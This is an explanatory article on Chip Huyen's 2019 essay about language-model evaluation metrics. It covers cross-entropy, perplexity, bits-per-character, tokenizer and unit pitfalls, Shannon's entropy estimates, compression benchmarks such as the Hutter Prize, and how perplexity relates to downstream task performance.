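# Chip Huyen's "Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling" (The Gradient, 2019)

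## The article and the measures it explains

*Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* (2019), an article by the computer scientist Chip Huyen, explains the metrics researchers use to score language models. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols, usually by predicting each symbol from the ones before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models. Huyen covers cross-entropy, perplexity, bits-per-character and bits-per-word, which all measure how well a model predicts a text. She explains what each one means and how to convert between them, asks how low the scores could go, and ends by arguing that they matter less than a model's performance on the tasks people use it for.

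The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published the article on 18 October 2019. At the time, Huyen worked on NVIDIA's Artificial Intelligence Applications team. She had two computer science degrees from Stanford, where she had also created and taught a course on the machine-learning library TensorFlow. She wrote the article partly because researchers had changed how they used language models. Systems such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 first learned to predict text, and researchers then reused them for other tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. Researchers also scored the models on those tasks, and Huyen thought the extra scores made models harder to compare. She also wrote it because of the answers she heard from job candidates, whom she liked to ask to explain perplexity, or the difference between cross-entropy and bits-per-character. Almost all knew the terms,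 but Huyen wrote that their answers "differ wildly from each other, if they answer at all."

The article became a teaching text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used language-model library, refers readers to it as a "fantastic blog post". *Measuring a Language Model*, a 2024 tutorial on the blog Skeptric, also recommends it for an overview.

### From probabilities to bits

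The symbols a model predicts can be characters, words or parts of words. Huyen's example of the last kind is "going" split into "go" and "ing". Whatever the unit, which researchers call a token, the model builds the probability of a whole text by the chain rule, multiplying the probability of each symbol given everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

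BERT, one of the models that prompted the article, fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so the article's definitions do not cover it. Huyen says she means only models that follow the chain rule, and Hugging Face gives the same warning.

Entropy is the average information per symbol of a source of text, in bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948. If P(x) is the probability of symbol x, then

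H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A symbol with probability 1/8 carries three bits, and the formula averages this quantity over all the symbols the source might produce. Letters in a real text depend on their neighbours, so Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, approximated the entropy of English with a series of values F_N, where F_N is the uncertainty about a letter when the previous N−1 letters are known. The uncertainty is 4.70 bits for 26 letters if their frequencies are unknown. Using the frequencies of single letters reduces it to 4.14 bits, pairs to 3.56 and triples to about 3.3. Shannon defined the entropy of the language as the limit of F_N as N approaches infinity.

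Cross-entropy brings in the model. Let P be the true distribution of the text and Q the model's. Then

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = H(P) + D_KL(P ‖ Q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits per symbol that come from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is never negative. Training can reduce only this term, because the entropy is a property of the text. If a model's cross-entropy is 1.2 bits per character on a source whose entropy is 1.0, the divergence is 0.2 bits per character. Nobody knows the true entropy of English, so the lower limit needs separate discussion.

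Nobody knows the full true distribution P either, so researchers take a test text, look up the probability the model gave to each symbol that came next, and average the negative logarithms. Thomas Bauwens (2024), in *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity*, derives this by assuming that P gives probability 1 to whatever symbol occurred, an assumption he calls dubious. The assumption isn't really needed, because the average is a sample estimate of the cross-entropy, as Skeptric treats it, and generally improves with more text.

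Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy:

PPL(P, Q) = 2^H(P, Q)

A cross-entropy of three bits per symbol gives a perplexity of 2³ = 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options. Bits-per-character (BPC) is cross-entropy averaged over characters, and bits-per-word (BPW) is cross-entropy averaged over words.

### Bits and nats

The choice of logarithm base causes a good deal of confusion. Information theorists use base 2 and measure in bits. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries in 2019, compute the loss with natural logarithms, which give a result in nats. Huyen says they do this because natural logarithms are faster to calculate. One bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

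If a model's cross-entropy is 4.8 bits per token, PyTorch would report it as 3.33, because it uses nats. Anyone who reads 3.33 as bits will compute a perplexity of 2^3.33, about 10, when the correct value is e^3.33, about 28. Perplexity is the same in either unit, provided the base of the exponent matches the base of the logarithm. Huyen asks authors to report entropy and cross-entropy in bits, so that readers can compare results without guessing the unit.

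### One prediction, three perplexities

The other source of confusion is the symbol, and here the numbers move much further. Huyen's own illustration of compression makes a convenient case. A model at 1.2 BPC reads a passage of 1,000 characters. Its probabilities allow a compressed version of about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. (A technique called arithmetic coding gets very close to this in practice: each successive token narrows an interval between 0 and 1 in proportion to its probability, and the compressed file is a number inside the final interval.)

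Now suppose a subword token averages four characters and a word averages 5.6, including the space after it. Dividing the text into tokens or words changes the number of units but not the total of 1,200 bits.

| Unit | Units in the passage | Bits per unit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Subword token | 250 | 4.8 | 28 |
| Word | about 179 | 6.72 | 105 |

The predictions are equally good in all three rows. A reader who saw 2.3 in one paper and 105 in another could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first model was far better.

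Skeptric's tutorial illustrates why smaller units produce lower perplexity. It runs the largest GPT-2 model on a sentence about a herd of unicorns. GPT-2 splits "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns". The model gives "unic" a probability of 0.04%, or about 11.4 bits, and then gives "orns" 99.96%, or almost zero bits. With these same predictions, the perplexity is nearly 2,700 if the word counts as one unit of 11.4 bits, but about 52 if it counts as two units averaging 5.7 bits each.

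For converting from characters to words, Huyen reports a formula that the researcher Alex Graves used in 2013:

word perplexity = 2^(5.6 × BPC)

The 5.6 is the average word length in Graves's dataset, and the formula gives the 105 in the table. Because the conversion is exponential, small differences in BPC produce larger differences in perplexity. Raising BPC from 1.2 to 1.25, a 4% increase, raises word perplexity by 21%, to 128. With an average word length of 5.5 characters instead of 5.6, 1.2 BPC gives a perplexity of 97.

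Huyen writes that BPC is specific to character-level models. That is narrower than it needs to be. Bauwens derives it for any model that predicts tokens:

BPC = (number of tokens ÷ number of characters) × log₂(token perplexity)

In the example, 250/1,000 × log₂ 28 gives 1.2 again. The derivation assumes that the text can be split into tokens in only one way. A subword vocabulary may contain "go", "ing" and "going", so the model can produce "going" in two ways, and the word's true probability is the sum of the two probabilities. Scoring only one split makes the model look slightly worse than it is, but summing over all the splits takes a lot of computation.

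### Shannon's word estimate

Shannon made a similar conversion in 1951, and Huyen draws a caution from it. He had no tables for sequences of more than three letters, but he did have word frequencies. These roughly follow Zipf's law: the nth most common word in English has a probability of about 0.1/n. Shannon ended the list at word 8,727, where he thought the probabilities added up to one, and calculated an entropy of 11.82 bits per word. He divided this by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter.

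Shannon judged 2.62 to be closer to F₅ or F₆ and warned against equating it with F_N at about N = 4.5. Letters within a word constrain one another strongly, but a block of four or five letters from running text often straddles two words, where the constraint is weaker.

Huyen repeats Shannon's figure of 11.82 bits, but it is wrong. *Zipf's law and entropy* (Yavuz, 1974) corrected both of Shannon's numbers. The probabilities sum to one at word 12,366, not at word 8,727, where the total is only about 0.965. Its abstract gives the entropy as 9.27 bits, probably with two digits swapped, since the sum comes to 9.72. *Study of Information-theoretic Properties of Arabic* (Al-Kadi, 1998) gives 9.71 and attributes Shannon's figure to a "computational slip". Entropies measured from real books are also closer to the lower value. *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* (2019) reports a word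 entropy of 10.27 bits for more than 40,000 English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and 9.45 bits after rare words are removed, leaving about 11,000 distinct words.

The corrected entropy lowers the figure per letter from 2.62 to 2.16 bits, which is below Shannon's rough estimate of 2.3 for F₈. Word frequencies alone therefore give as low an entropy per letter as letter statistics over more than eight letters. The match with F₅ or F₆ that Huyen repeats does not hold, and the correction strengthens Shannon's warning.

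It is still correct to divide bits per word by word length. A code that needs 9.72 bits for a word of 4.5 letters needs 2.16 bits per letter. Given the warning, though, one cannot infer from this figure which letter-based model would do equally well. Huyen concludes that the boundary problem disappears for word models that look at sequences of two or more words, because the spaces are then part of the sequence, and that one can comfortably divide by average word length. For a model's score, the division works at any sequence length, as long as the bits and the characters come from the same text.

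### Where the spaces go

Counting the space as a character lowers the entropy per character, because the space adds to the character count but carries hardly any information. Shannon noted that it is almost completely redundant in longer sequences, since a reader who knows the words can nearly always tell where they end. From the same 9.71 bits per word, Al-Kadi gives English 2.16 bits per letter without the space and 1.77 with it.

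Huyen points out that the same problem occurs with subword models. GPT-2 attaches a space to the front of most words, so its token for "perfect" in the middle of a sentence has eight characters. Counting only the seven letters makes the BPC too high. In the 1,000-character passage, leaving out the roughly 179 spaces would raise the BPC from 1.2 to 1.46 with no change in the model. It is safest to count every character of the original text, including spaces, regardless of how the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) groups them.

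Huyen advises stating whether a score is per character, per subword or per word, and stating the context length, meaning how much preceding text the model could see. Context length can affect the score more than readers might expect. Hugging Face scored a large GPT-2 model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and got a perplexity of 19.64. When the blocks overlapped by half, which gave the model more context for most predictions, perplexity fell to 16.53. In its documentation, Hugging Face says 19.64 is about the same as the 19.93 in OpenAI's GPT-2 paper. According to Skeptric, that comparison mixes units because Hugging Face averaged over GPT-2's tokens when it should have averaged over words. Huyen's article, which the documentation recommends, warns against this mistake.

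### Bytes, tokenizers and languages

Stating the unit lets readers see when two scores are not comparable, but it doesn't make them comparable. This problem comes up often because nearly all large models now predict subwords, and each model family has its own tokenizer.

Jessica Taylor and Vie McCoy measured its size in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They ran 18 models from five families on WikiText-2. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer split the text into 288,768 tokens, while the tokenizer for Mixtral, a family of models from the French company Mistral, split it into 328,704, or 13.8% more. Taylor and McCoy put the models on one scale by dividing each model's total cross-entropy by Llama 3's token count. This is equivalent to raising the model's perplexity to the power of its own token count divided by Llama 3's. The adjustment increased Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity by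 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99.

The adjustment reversed some rankings. Before it, Mixtral 8x7B scored better than Google's Gemma 3 27B, 4.10 to 4.74 (lower is better); afterwards it scored worse, 4.99 to 4.90. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B likewise fell behind Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the order stayed the same, and these were close results on a single dataset, but people use metrics to choose between models that are close. Using Llama 3 as the reference affects the size of the adjusted numbers but not their order.

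Bits-per-byte (BPB) gets the same result without a reference tokenizer. It is the number of bits a model needs to encode a text, divided by the number of bytes in the original file. A character in plain English text normally takes one byte, so the model at 1.2 BPC also scores 1.2 BPB. Huyen does not discuss BPB, though researchers were already using it when she wrote. The GPT-2 paper, whose scores Skeptric reproduces, reports that the largest model scored 0.93 BPB on one dataset, 0.98 BPC on another and a word perplexity of 17.48 on a third.

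For two models reading the same text in the same language, BPB mostly solves the problem of comparing models with different tokenizers. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) slightly more cautiously call such comparisons "potentially fair" once the scores share a unit such as characters. The context length and any cleaning of the text still have to match. For example, the WikiText version Huyen describes replaces rare words with a placeholder, so a model tested on it doesn't have to predict those words.

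Neither BPB nor BPC is a reliable yardstick for comparing models across languages. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic one and three for most Chinese characters. A Russian model at 1.2 BPC would therefore score a little over 0.6 BPB, purely because of the encoding. When Poelman and de Lhoneux trained small models on United Nations documents in six languages and tested them on translations of the same sentences, Chinese was the outlier on BPC, probably because it needs far fewer characters to express the same content. Dividing the total bits by the length of the English version instead reduced that gap but made French the outlier, because the French translations were long.

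They also found a problem that changing the divisor cannot fix. They took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German translations by humans, and scored all five versions. If the scores reflected a difference between the languages, the English sentence should score above all four German ones or below all four. With separate models for English and German, the English score fell among the German scores in 50% of cases on BPC and 47% on average loss per token, so in those cases the choice of translation determined which language looked harder.

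Averages over the full set were steadier. All four original German sets scored between 2.09 and 2.20 BPC, below the 2.27 for English. To reverse that result, the researchers had to sort the translations so that one set held the easiest version of every sentence and another the hardest, which widened the German range to 1.82 to 2.44. Ordinary test sets are not sorted this way, but each sorted set still matches the English in meaning, sentence by sentence, so shared meaning does not guarantee a fair comparison. Poelman and de Lhoneux did not test BPB, but switching to bytes would change only the divisor, and a less predictable translation would still take more bits to encode.

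## How low the scores can go

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a classifier that is right 99.9999% of the time has almost no room to improve. For cross-entropy, the best possible score isn't obvious. Huyen gives the example of a language model with a cross-entropy of 7. Unless researchers know the lowest cross-entropy any model could reach on that text, they can't tell how much the model could still improve or how much to invest in improving it.

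### The mathematical limits

Entropy can't be lower than zero, which it reaches when the next symbol is certain. Huyen writes that only a language with exactly one symbol has zero entropy, which is true for symbols taken one at a time but not for running text. A language that repeats "ab" forever has two symbols, but its entropy is zero because each letter determines the next.

Entropy is highest when every symbol is equally likely, whatever came before it. With V symbols, the maximum is log₂ V bits. English written with 26 letters and a space has an entropy of at most log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per character. Huyen uses an estimate that the average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 words, which gives a maximum of 15.36 bits per word.

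A model's cross-entropy can exceed these maximums, and it is infinite if a symbol occurs that the model assigned zero probability. But giving all 27 characters equal probability always scores 4.75 bits, so a model that scores higher is worse than a uniform guess.

Cross-entropy can never fall below entropy. Huyen states this limit in terms of the text the model learned from, but the limit is the entropy of the text used for scoring. A model trained on legal contracts could score below the entropy of contracts if it were tested on nursery rhymes.

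### Why more context helps on average

The limits so far put the entropy of English between 0 and 4.75 bits per character. To narrow the range, one has to know how much the preceding text reveals about the next letter, which is what Shannon's F_N measures. If b is a block of N−1 symbols and j is the symbol after it, then

F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

Huyen tries to prove that F_N never rises as N grows. The result is correct, but in one step of the proof she wrongly assumes that an extra symbol of context always makes the actual next symbol more probable.

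Suppose a language has two letters, a and b, and each letter repeats the one before it 90% of the time. Both letters are equally common, so without context each has a probability of 0.5, and F₁ is 1 bit. Given the previous letter, a repeat has a probability of 0.9 and takes only 0.15 bits to encode. A switch has a probability of 0.1 and takes 3.32 bits, compared with 1 bit without context. The average, F₂, is 0.47 bits, so context helps overall even though it makes the actual letter less probable a tenth of the time.

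The drop from F_N to F_(N+1) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-symbol probabilities given the longer context and those given the shorter one, averaged over all the longer contexts. This divergence can't be negative, so neither can the drop. Less formally, an extra symbol can't make prediction worse on average, because the predictor can ignore it. The argument assumes that the statistics of the language stay the same throughout the text. Shannon similarly proved that an ideal guesser with one more letter of context is at least as likely to find the next letter within any given number of guesses.

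This is why Huyen wants context length reported. Given unlimited text, a model that uses the previous 32 symbols should generally score better than one that uses 24. She adds that the longer context may not help when text is limited, because the model may not encounter long sequences often enough to learn from them.

### Guessing and betting

Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a person predict it. He took 100 samples of 15 letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject guessed each letter until they got it right, using letter and word frequency tables. In a similar test, the subject knew the previous 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. Huyen describes the whole experiment as 100 samples of 100 characters. Shannon used the numbers of guesses to derive a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.3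 bits per character.

Shannon got a range because the number of guesses shows only how the subject ranked the letters. A correct first guess may come from near certainty or from a slight preference. Matt Mahoney explains in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that the lower bound would be exact if the subject were always choosing among equally likely letters, and the upper bound would be exact if every letter were equally hard to predict, but neither is true of English. He used a simple letter-based model to estimate where the true value lies between the bounds, and concluded that it is probably below about 1 bit, or 1.1 if one smooths Shannon's data first.

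Huyen noticed that Shannon's estimate for seven-letter sequences is higher than the one for six, which contradicts the rule that F_N never rises as N grows. This is probably due to chance, since there were only 100 trials at each length. The subject's first guess was right 58 times with five letters known, 48 times with six and 66 times with seven.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guesses with bets, which do reveal probabilities. At each letter, the subject divided their money among the 27 characters, and the amount placed on the right one paid 27 times the stake. If S is the factor by which the money has grown after n letters, then

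cross-entropy = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

Cover and King used 75-letter passages from the same Jefferson biography and 220-letter passages from a second book. Combining the subjects' bets on the Jefferson text gave 1.25 bits per character. At that rate, the money grows about elevenfold with every letter. The figure equals the entropy only if the bets match the true probabilities, and otherwise it is too high. Mahoney points out that people are biased when they assign probabilities and that the procedure is tedious.

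### Compression

A compression program that predicts each character gives another upper estimate. Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996) used a method that counts which characters have followed the previous few. With up to five characters of context, the method scored 1.461 BPC on the last chapter of the Jefferson biography, worse than Cover and King's bettors.

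Huyen also discusses a prize that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered since 2006 for compressing Wikipedia. The prize at first used enwik8, a file with the first 100 million bytes of one version of the English Wikipedia. When Huyen wrote, Alexander Rhatushnyak held the record, having compressed the file to 15,284,944 bytes, or about 1.223 BPC. She lists this next to the 0.99 BPC that Transformer-XL, a neural language model, achieved on enwik8 in 2019.

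The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a prize entry's size includes the program that decompresses the file. Rhatushnyak's program took up only 42,448 bytes, and leaving it out would lower the score only to 1.219. Under the same rule, a trained neural model's score can rise far more. Tacconelli (2026) built a compressor called Nacrith around a small language model and reached 0.939 bits per byte on enwik8, but the model's weights take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the uncompressed file. The scores also cover different text. A prize entry has to encode all of enwik8, while researchers usually train a model on the first 90 million bytes and score it on the last 5 million.

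Huyen also writes that a text with a BPC of 1.2 can't be compressed to less than 1.2 bits per character. That is true, on average, if 1.2 is the entropy of the source. If 1.2 is a model's score, the limit holds only for compression that uses that model's predictions, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. A better model can compress the text further. The best score on enwik8 was 1.466 just before the Hutter Prize began, and Rhatushnyak's successive entries lowered it to 1.223.

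The contest now uses enwik9, a file ten times as large, and limits entries to about 50 hours of computing and 10 GB of memory. In April 2026 the official Hutter Prize page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed the record as 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in 2024 with a program called *fx2-cmix*. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, which builds on another program derived from theirs, may soon beat that record or may already have done so.

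Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark uses the same file and also counts the decompressor, but allows far more computation. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a way to use a neural network there without storing all its weights. The compressed file includes a 4.33 MB starting model, which the program expands to 163 million parameters and keeps training on the text as it compresses. The decompressor repeats the same training, so it can rebuild the larger model. The total was 105,388,353 bytes, the second-best score when it was submitted in September 2026. The program takes about a week on two high-end NVIDIA processors. By late November, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026), a dozen compressors could beat that score, all of them hybrids that don't rely on a neural network alone.

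Large pretrained models do much better if their size is ignored. Tsai (2026) used them to compress enwik9 to as little as 8.5% of its original size. When the model's size is included, Tsai's best result was around 18%, much worse than the specialised programs.

| System | Text | Bits per byte | Counts the program and model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhatushnyak (2017) | enwik8 | 1.223 | Yes |
| Transformer-XL (2019) | enwik8, test part | 0.99 | No |
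| Nacrith, by Tacconelli | enwik8 | 0.939 | No |
| *fx2-cmix* | enwik9 | 0.886 | Yes |
| tufazip, by He | enwik9 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Tsai, raw | enwik9 | 0.68 | No |
| Tsai, adjusted for model size | enwik9 | about 1.44 | Yes |

These numbers are a poor guide to the entropy of English prose. The files contain links and formatting codes as well as sentences, and Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, asks whether the programs are learning syntax and meaning "or just formatting". Fraser adds that it must be possible to tailor a program heavily to enwik9. Pretrained models were probably trained on much of Wikipedia, which gives them a different advantage. Tacconelli checked for this by testing Nacrith on a document published after the model's training data ended. It scored 0.723 bits per byte, which is evidence against memorisation, though from a single document.

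### Estimates from large language models

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) also estimated the entropy of English, using a large language model in place of Shannon's human subject. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, they ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 925 short stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token. At their estimate of three to four characters per token, that is between 0.92 and 1.23 BPC. They found lower rates for children's stories and higher ones for poetry, so the entropy of English depends on the kind of text.

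How low the scores can go also depends on how much context the model gets. Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at around 100 letters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on web pages. At 100 characters of context, the scores were within Shannon's bounds, but they kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers also counted pairs of characters without using a model, and found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. This supports the view that the long-range structure is in the text and is not a quirk of the models.

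Scheibner and colleagues say their results are consistent with a 1990 conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. If so, the answer to Huyen's question depends on the context length, with no fixed minimum above zero. The evidence is far from settling this, because the decline is slow, nobody knows what happens beyond 10,000 characters, and the scores for poetry did seem to level off. The researchers could not tell whether differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

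### Huyen's own measurements

Huyen tried to find the limit for particular datasets by computing F_N from counts of the sequences in them. She used WikiText, SimpleBooks and Google Books, a collection of word sequences from more than 5 million books. She created SimpleBooks herself, though she doesn't mention this in the article. *SimpleBooks* (Nguyen, 2019), the paper that introduced it, has a single author, Huyen Nguyen of NVIDIA, whose email address begins "chipn" and who cites software from Chip Huyen's GitHub account. She selected 1,573 Project Gutenberg books, mostly for children, that have small vocabularies for their length.

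For sequences of letters, most of Huyen's values fell within the ranges Shannon had given, and she was impressed that he came so close with the resources of 1950. For words, the best perplexity on WikiText-103, the larger version of WikiText, was then 16.4, or 4.04 bits per word, about halfway between her values of F₃ and F₄ for that dataset. Because F_N kept falling as sequences got longer, she concluded that the best models were still far from the best possible score.

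F_N computed from a finite sample falls towards zero as N grows, whatever the language is like, because most long word sequences occur only once in a dataset. If a sequence occurs once, only one word follows it, so the calculation gives that word a probability of 1.

An extreme case shows how large the error can be. Suppose someone draws 103 million words, the size of WikiText-103, at random from a list of 42,000 equally likely words. Context doesn't help predict the next word, so the true F_N is 15.36 bits for every N, and no model can do better. The measured F₁ would be correct. But there are 1.76 billion possible pairs of words, so most pairs that occur would occur only once. The measured F₂ would be about 11.2 bits and the measured F₃ less than 0.1. By Huyen's reasoning, a perfect model of this text, scoring 15.36 bits, would seem far from the limit.

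The length of any text also limits its measured F values. The values F₁ to F_N add up to the entropy of N-word sequences, and a sample of T words contains at most T such sequences, so the sum can't exceed log₂ T. For 103 million words, that is 26.6 bits. Because the values don't rise with N, F₇ can be at most a seventh of this, or 3.8 bits. Any text of that length, even random words, would therefore have a measured F₇ below the 4.04 bits of the 2019 record.

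Huyen also tested N-gram models on text they hadn't seen. These models predict each word from counts of what followed the previous N−1 words, and they barely improved once N went above 4. If the continuing fall in F_N reflected real predictability, longer sequences should have helped them more.

Sample size also explains why the F_N values of WikiText-2 fall quickly. WikiText-2 is a version of WikiText-103 with only 2 million words, and each distinct word appears 63 times on average, compared with 386 times in the larger version. Huyen took the quick fall in F_N as the reason models easily overfit WikiText-2, meaning that they memorise the training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. But the small sample causes both the quick fall and the overfitting.

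Her conclusion was still right. In Taylor and McCoy's comparison, Google's Gemma 3 27B had an adjusted perplexity of 4.90 per token on WikiText-2, which has the same test articles as WikiText-103. The test text has about 245,000 words, so this works out to a perplexity of roughly 6.5 per word, or 2.7 bits per word. Some of the gain may come from the model having seen the articles in training, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

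Huyen recommends that anyone releasing a text dataset publish F_N for its training, validation and test parts. These figures could mislead when the parts differ in size. SimpleBooks has 92 million words for training and only 200,000 for testing, so the values can sum to at most 26.4 bits for the training part and 17.6 bits for the test part. At longer sequence lengths, the test part would look far more predictable even if the writing were identical. One remedy is to leave out rare sequences, as *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) does in estimating 0.77 BPC for prose from Project Gutenberg, though the result can then depend on the cutoff for "rare". A simpler remedy is to publish an N-gram model's score on text held back from training, which Huyen had already calculated for WikiText and SimpleBooks.

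## Whether lower perplexity means a more useful model

Huyen argues that when researchers plan to adapt a language model to downstream tasks, such as detecting paraphrases or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, performance on those tasks matters more than an intrinsic metric such as perplexity. She adds that papers rarely report how the two are related and that nobody had researched the correlation. She cites XLNet's developers, who found that further training did not help on downstream tasks, but also RoBERTa's, who found that lower perplexity went with better accuracy. She concludes that perplexity is still a useful indicator and is unlikely to go away.

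The argument depends on how closely perplexity correlates with task performance. If the correlation were perfect, nobody would have to choose between the two measures, and perplexity would usually take fewer resources to measure.

### XLNet and RoBERTa

XLNet predicts words in a random order so that it learns to use context from both sides of a word. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained the largest version for 500,000 steps. They reported that it still underfit, meaning it had not learned all the patterns in the data, but that "continuing training did not help downstream tasks". Huyen reads this as a claim that a better language model does not always do better on downstream tasks.

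The remark doesn't show that. Yang and colleagues give no figures for the extra training and don't say that the loss kept falling. They attribute the result to the model being too small to make full use of the data. If so, its predictions may also have stopped improving, leaving no gain to carry over to the tasks.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the opposite view. Yang and colleagues took the design of Transformer-XL, then a leading language model, and trained it to fill in blanks as BERT does. The resulting model beat BERT on two reading tests, by 65.0 to 64.3 on RACE and by 79.6 to 76.3 on SQuAD 2.0, but scored 0.2 points lower on a sentiment test. They took this as a sign that progress in language modelling carries over to other tasks. But they didn't report perplexities for the two models, so this evidence is indirect as well.

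In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) report perplexities for BERT trained with three batch sizes (the number of text sequences the model processes between updates), keeping the total computation the same.

| Batch size | Perplexity | Entailment accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.99 | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| 2K | 3.68 | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| 8K | 3.77 | 84.6% | 92.8% |

The model with the lowest perplexity did best on both tasks. But the 8K model had a better perplexity than the 256 model and was slightly worse at entailment. Sentiment accuracy rises as perplexity falls across all three models, but only by 0.2 points in total. Elsewhere in the paper, a small change in how the training procedure hides words moved sentiment accuracy by 0.4 points. Three models with such similar results can't establish a correlation.

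### Perplexity for fill-in-the-blank models

Huyen cites RoBERTa's perplexity, then writes that perplexity "was never defined" for the fill-in-the-blank task. But RoBERTa's developers did calculate a figure. The training procedure selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals. Applying the usual perplexity formula to those predictions gives a number like 3.99.

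Huyen is right that this is not perplexity as her article defines it, because multiplying the predicted probabilities doesn't give a probability for the whole text. Yang and colleagues give the example "New York is a city" with the first two words hidden. BERT predicts both "New" and "York" from "is a city" alone, so neither prediction takes the other into account.

Researchers later adopted a measure called pseudo-perplexity, which hides one token at a time and leaves all the others visible. For a text of n tokens,

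pseudo-perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ P(wₜ | all the other tokens))

The model has to make a separate prediction for each hidden token, so scoring a long text takes a lot of computation.

Huyen expected context on both sides to make prediction easier. "I want to __" could continue in countless ways, but "I want to __ a glass of water" leaves few options. On average she is right, for the same reason that F_N never rises as N grows. This means that pseudo-perplexity and ordinary perplexity are not comparable. Suppose a language has only two equally common texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles". A perfect left-to-right model needs one bit for the first word and none for the second, which is 0.5 bits per word and a perplexity of 1.41. A perfect fill-in-the-blank model is always given the other word, so its pseudo-perplexity is 1, the score for a text with no information. Pseudo-perplexity can help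 compare fill-in-the-blank models that share a tokenizer, but it can fall below the limit that entropy sets for ordinary perplexity.

### Two decades of speech recognition

Huyen's claim that nobody had researched the correlation is wrong, unless she meant only the new pretrained models. Speech researchers had studied it since at least the 1990s. Speech recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which scored how well possible words matched the recording, with a language model, which scored how likely those words were. Researchers could therefore swap the language model and see how the word error rate changed. One such study, *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld, 1998), has almost the same title as Huyen's article.

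In simple cases, perplexity and word error rate rose and fell together. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment in which Lee and Chen changed only a speech recogniser's language model. When the model used one previous word, perplexity was 110 and the recogniser got 7.4% of words wrong. When it used two, perplexity fell to 58 and the error rate to 5.1%.

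The relationship weakened as the models became more varied. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf wrote in *A new metric for stochastic language model evaluation* (1999) that perplexity correlated well with word error rate for simple N-gram models but reportedly correlated poorly for more complicated ones. Clarkson and Robinson, in *Towards improved language model evaluation measures* (1999), called the weak correlation "a major problem" for language model developers. Both groups proposed replacements that they found correlated better with recognition accuracy.

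Comparisons between different kinds of speech were worse still. A lecture slide, ISIP's *PERFORMANCE VS. PERPLEXITY*, lists a perplexity of 200 to 250 and an error rate of 20% for broadcast news. Conversational speech has a lower perplexity, 100 to 150, but an error rate of 30%. The slide also gives a formula from William Fisher of the US standards agency NIST:

word error rate (%) ≈ −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity)

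At a perplexity of 225, the formula predicts an error rate of about 38%, nearly twice the rate the slide lists for broadcast news. A formula like this may fit one set of recordings, but it clearly doesn't fit others. Words that sound alike cause errors no matter how well the language model predicts text.

### Equal loss, different results

The studies of pretrained models that Huyen wanted came later. An early one, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), showed that models with the same loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. Loss here means cross-entropy, so models with the same tokenizer and equal loss on the same text also have equal perplexity. The researchers used artificial text, some of it generated from a random grammar. This let them calculate the lowest possible loss, which nobody can do for English, and train models until the models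 nearly reached it.

For the grammar text, the minimum loss was 3.196. A normally trained model reached 3.204, and a second model of the same size, trained with an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on other tasks, reached 3.206. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. On one such task, the classifier for the normal model scored 89.9% and the classifier for the second model scored 83.1%, although the two models' losses were almost identical.

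They also tested a hypothetical model that stored the exact probability of every possible word. Its loss was perfect, but a classifier using those probabilities scored only 71.2%. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the words that occur. Adapting a model to a new task also uses the model's intermediate computations, which can differ between two models that produce the same probabilities.

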